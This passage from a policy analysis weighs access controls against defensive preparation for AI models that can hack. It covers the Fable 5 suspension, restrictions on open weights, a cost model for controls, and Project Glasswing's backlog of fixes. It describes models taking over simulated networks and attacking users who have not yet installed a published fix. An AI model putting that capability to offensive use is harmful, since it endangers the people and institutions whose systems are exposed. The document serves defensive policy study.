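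Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the suspension frustrated security companies, some of the users the government presumably wanted to help. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the policy expert Dean Ball, who called the order "cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus replied that Anthropic had invited it by describing its product as a weapon. Anthropic disputed the decision but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

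In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which showed what the company might accept. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed and would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

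The June directive would almost certainly have failed that court test, because other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had reported. But the government might also fail the test with a dangerous model. A result like the one on Zero Energy shows that a model can take over a simulated network, and a judge could reasonably say that this doesn't make a catastrophe imminent. By the time the evidence was strong enough, customers would probably already have the model. A law could avoid both problems by letting officials hold a release for two or three weeks if they give written reasons, and requiring court approval for a longer hold.

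### Limits on publishing weights

The strictest controls are meant to keep weights off the public internet, or at least to keep people from using them. American officials have considered several since 2025, mostly aimed at Chinese developers.

- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence (Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026)).
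- Officials drafted an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted, according to Tom's Hardware.
- The Decoder, citing the New York Times, adds sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

These efforts revived after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta then joined more than 20 technology companies in urging the government to avoid broad restrictions on open weights (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). The administration backed off for the time being. Its August framework for testing new models explicitly does not restrict open models after release (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise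 the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

None of these measures could recall weights people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are an obvious candidate, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own. A cloud ban would hinder a small-time criminal, but probably not a foreign intelligence service with its own servers.

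It would also affect many honest users. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 29% used nothing else. Open models let a hospital keep its data on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw them overnight, as Fable 5 was withdrawn from its customers. A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most of these users, but somebody would have to test each model to decide whether the rule applied.

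### Does delay prevent harm?

People who favour strict controls argue that the controls give defenders time to repair their systems. Opponents reply that controls on a few companies become useless once a comparable model is public, and that until then they mostly hold back defenders. Opponents also worry that controls will concentrate power. Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks, who have both advised the White House, argue that banning Chinese models would hand the market to the leading American laboratories.

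The best evidence for delay comes from the Mythos models. The restrictions on Mythos 5 kept its level of hacking ability from most people for up to 148 days, until Kimi's weights became public. AISI puts the usual lag at four to seven months, which suggests that this case was not exceptional.

The restrictions on Mythos 5 have had much less effect since November, because an attacker can use Kimi instead. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls are still useful, since no open-weight model has yet solved Zero Energy. The opponents are right only about abilities that open-weight models have already matched. Developers and governments should therefore attach each control to an ability, such as taking over a hardened network, and relax it when an open-weight model passes the test for that ability.

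The June suspension had a weaker basis. The behaviour in Amazon's report was already available elsewhere, so removing Fable 5 couldn't keep it from anyone. A short suspension was easier to justify if officials feared that the same technique might unlock the rest of the model's hacking ability, which no open-weight model matched until the autumn.

The lag between the best models and open-weight ones affects the dispute over power, though it can't settle it alone. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can use an open-weight model a few months behind the best one, which limits the harm of being refused. A successful ban on open weights would make attackers wait longer, but it would also remove the firm's alternative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that open models potentially present a higher risk, but has suggested testing all powerful models, not just open ones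 (Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)). Equal tests would at least make it harder for a large company to use safety rules against rivals that release open models.

### A worked choice for one capability

Suppose a new closed model can take over a well-defended company network, and its developer has no programme for vetting customers. An official expects a foreign laboratory to publish the weights of an equally capable model after L months. The value of a control over that time is

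V = L × (s × H − c) − F

where H is the damage attackers would do each month if everyone had the model without safeguards, s is the share of that damage the control prevents, c is its monthly cost to legitimate users, and F is the cost of setting it up. The figures below are invented, in millions of pounds, with H at 10. The licence covers every domestic developer, which is why it prevents more damage than one company's programme, and requires each of them to vet customers and keep its weights private.

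| Control | s | c | F | Value if L = 2 | Value if L = 5 | Value if L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 50% | 1 | 2 | **6** | 18 | 46 |
| Filters and trusted access | 80% | 2 | 10 | 2 | **20** | 62 |
| Licence | 95% | 2.5 | 18 | −4 | 17 | **66** |

If the lag is two months, the official should choose filters, because the stricter controls would have too little time to recover their set-up costs. Trusted access becomes the best choice at four months and the licence at eight. The measured lag for hacking is four to seven months, so trusted access is best there, though by only £1 million at seven months.

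The choice depends heavily on set-up costs. A developer that already vets customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, might be able to add the new capability to its programme for £3 million instead of £10 million. Trusted access would then beat filters even with a lag of two months. The licence is worth £7 million a month, so a one-month delay in passing the law would erase its £4 million lead at 12 months. If attackers would do only £2 million of damage a month, none of the three controls would be worth having at any lag.

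The official doesn't need to know the lag exactly. Because the value rises linearly with L, an even chance of two or 12 months gives the same expected value as a known lag of seven months, and trusted access is narrowly the best choice.

The formula also treats every month of delay as equally useful. If companies need six months to strengthen their networks, a two-month delay may achieve little, while a 12-month delay may let nearly all of them finish. That would make strict controls even less attractive at short lags and more attractive at long ones.

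## Using the time before a capability is widely available

Access controls usually only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, so their value depends on what defenders do during the delay. If nobody repairs software in the five months before attackers get a new hacking ability, the attacks come five months later and do the same damage.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the most advanced models gain a capability and ends when anyone can get a model that has it. During that time, defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

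Toner was replying to people who want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to match, so keeping everyone from an AI that could help a novice attack the power grid requires watching more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

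Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide release for a limited time, and forecasters can identify dangerous abilities earlier. If defenders act on the forecast, an official who correctly predicts an ability three months before any model has it adds three months to the buffer without restricting anyone.

A buffer can also disappear. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. A new scaffold could do this, and defenders who watched only frontier models would get no warning.

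### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders can do before a capability is widely available. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Access controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three without changing which models exist or who has them.

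Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff.

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and the police can prosecute offenders.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
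- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files can't trust them.

Remedies for an attack on the power grid include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. These work whichever flaw the attacker used, so they are useful even when the details of a forecast are wrong.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. They warn that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action, since governments took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were well known.

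### Comparing preparation time with the access lag

For a software flaw, preparation succeeds if

time to find + time to fix + time to deploy < access lag

AISI put the lag for hacking at four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives realistic times for the second stage. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and by convention a finder gives developers up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. For the third stage, installation, the table uses a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October, that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The table's other numbers are assumptions.

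| Situation | Find, confirm and report | Write the fix | Install it | Total | Days to spare, 4-month lag | Days to spare, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company repairs its own website | 7 days | 14 | 0 | 21 | 101 | 192 |
| The developer is quick, and users update at the typical pace | 14 | 14 | 90 | 118 | 4 | 95 |
| The developer needs the full 90 days | 14 | 90 | 90 | 194 | −72 | 19 |
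| The report also waits two months for review | 74 | 90 | 90 | 254 | −132 | −41 |

With a four-month lag, even a quick developer has only four days to spare. A queue at any stage would use those up.

The real margins are smaller, because most defenders don't get the new model on the first day. Anthropic's large customers, for example, had a head start of only 75 days with Mythos 5, which is too short for the second row. Once a fix is published, the access lag no longer protects users who haven't installed it, because attackers can study what the fix changed, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and attack those users.

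### Project Glasswing

The largest trial of this approach is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April. It gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The founding members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 partners were taking part by May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

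In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't check most of them.

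Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of the results on a dashboard. The May figures below come from the progress report and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the count. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
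|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws. The real backlog is smaller, since some reports are mistaken or duplicates. But two days after the November count, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. By then, maintainers had fixed about one in eight reported flaws, and Anthropic notes that a released fix may not be widely installed.

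Critics often quote a lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

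### Where the work stalled

The first backlog was in checking the reported flaws, before maintainers heard about them. Anthropic sends most findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376, or 17% of the total. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

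A second backlog formed among the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source programme. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that the number of people able to make repairs mattered more than the model's skill.

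In October, Anthropic tried to shorten the first queue with OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports directly to projects that sign up, leaving their maintainers to check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the results for 34 reports about the program curl. Its maintainers rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen reports that curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of an "avalanche" of them from all sources.

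Garrity also objects to Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for the share of findings that are real. Anthropic says this covers only the findings its outside firms reviewed, and counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the unreviewed reports, and an even poorer one to how many reports are worth a maintainer's time.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint about the May results. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details while almost nothing had been patched. Anthropic replies that details would help attackers until users have updated. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the finding. That is a fair answer for individual flaws, but outsiders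 still can't verify the partners' totals.

VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would produce the same result.

Some attackers may have been able to find flaws without waiting for a model like Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, defenders' head start was much shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

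Glasswing passed the test for companies that could repair their own software, but not for much of the open-source software that everyone else depends on. More scanning would do little for those projects until they have more people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic partly accepts this, and said when it expanded Glasswing that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

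### Why biology takes longer

In cyber defence, AI can speed up finding and fixing security flaws. A model can write a fix and run the program's tests in minutes, and the developer can then send it to millions of machines. Each machine is safer as soon as it has the fix, even if others don't.

Biological defences depend much more on physical work. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing vaccines and antiviral drugs, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. AI may help design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. AI may also help with screening. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) lists malicious DNA designs among the patterns that defensive AI could learn to recognise.

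Even with better detection, screening DNA orders gives limited protection until nearly every supplier takes part. If 90% of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one of the other 10%. Getting nearly all of them to screen requires agreement among companies and governments in many countries.

Screening matters more as models spread to private computers. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can detect misuse there, so the supplier of the materials may be the first outsider who could notice an attempt to make a biological weapon.

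If a defence takes B months to build and the access lag is L months, defenders must begin B − L months before any laboratory has the dangerous ability. For example, if a screening system takes three years to build and the lag is six months, work would have to start two and a half years before the ability first appears, so it would have to rely on a forecast. The lag is uncertain here, because AISI cautions against applying its hacking estimate to other abilities.

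Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's own assessment. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices, so she may have been early. For defences that take a long time to build, preparing too early is better than preparing too late, because protective equipment and disease monitoring would help in a natural pandemic even if the AI threat never arrived.

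### Objections to relying on preparation

Some defences will take years to put in place, however early the warning. Toner concedes that overhauling security at power and water companies may be extremely difficult, and that several new threats could arrive at once. Defenders can partly compensate with measures that don't depend on a particular patch. Anthropic's progress report recommends safer default settings, a second login step and full activity logs. A hospital can also practise working without its computers. If even these measures would take too long, the case for stricter access controls is stronger, because the extra months would protect people who have no alternative.

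A related objection is that the weakest institutions adapt last. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as built for projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the projects with the longest queues get the least from it. Averages can hide this problem. If 80% of hospitals install a fix in 30 days and the rest take 300, the average is 84 days, which is within a four-month lag, but a fifth of hospitals are still exposed when the lag ends. An official should apply the test to the slowest group whose failure would cause serious harm.

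The best response is to protect weak institutions in ways that require little work from them. A software supplier can install updates automatically, and a government can pay maintainers of widely used programs or run security services for small hospitals. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. But somebody still has to replace old equipment that can't accept updates.

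Developers could also use preparation as an excuse for release, citing a few months of early access as proof that the public is ready. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale 18 days after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a model, but it relied on new filters rather than on the progress of repairs.

Some groups prefer defence to strict controls as a matter of principle. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that too much emphasis on nonproliferation would weaken American security. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls were enormously costly, even though inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium. Neither argument shows that defenders will be ready on a given date. Toner herself supports limited delays, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time.

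A developer could make the excuse harder to use by announcing in advance what must happen before each stage of release. A condition such as "independent scans find the fix on 90% of exposed machines" would be better than a fixed number of days or a count of flaws found. The condition would bind only the developer that adopted it, so defenders should still plan for a rival to publish an equally capable model first.
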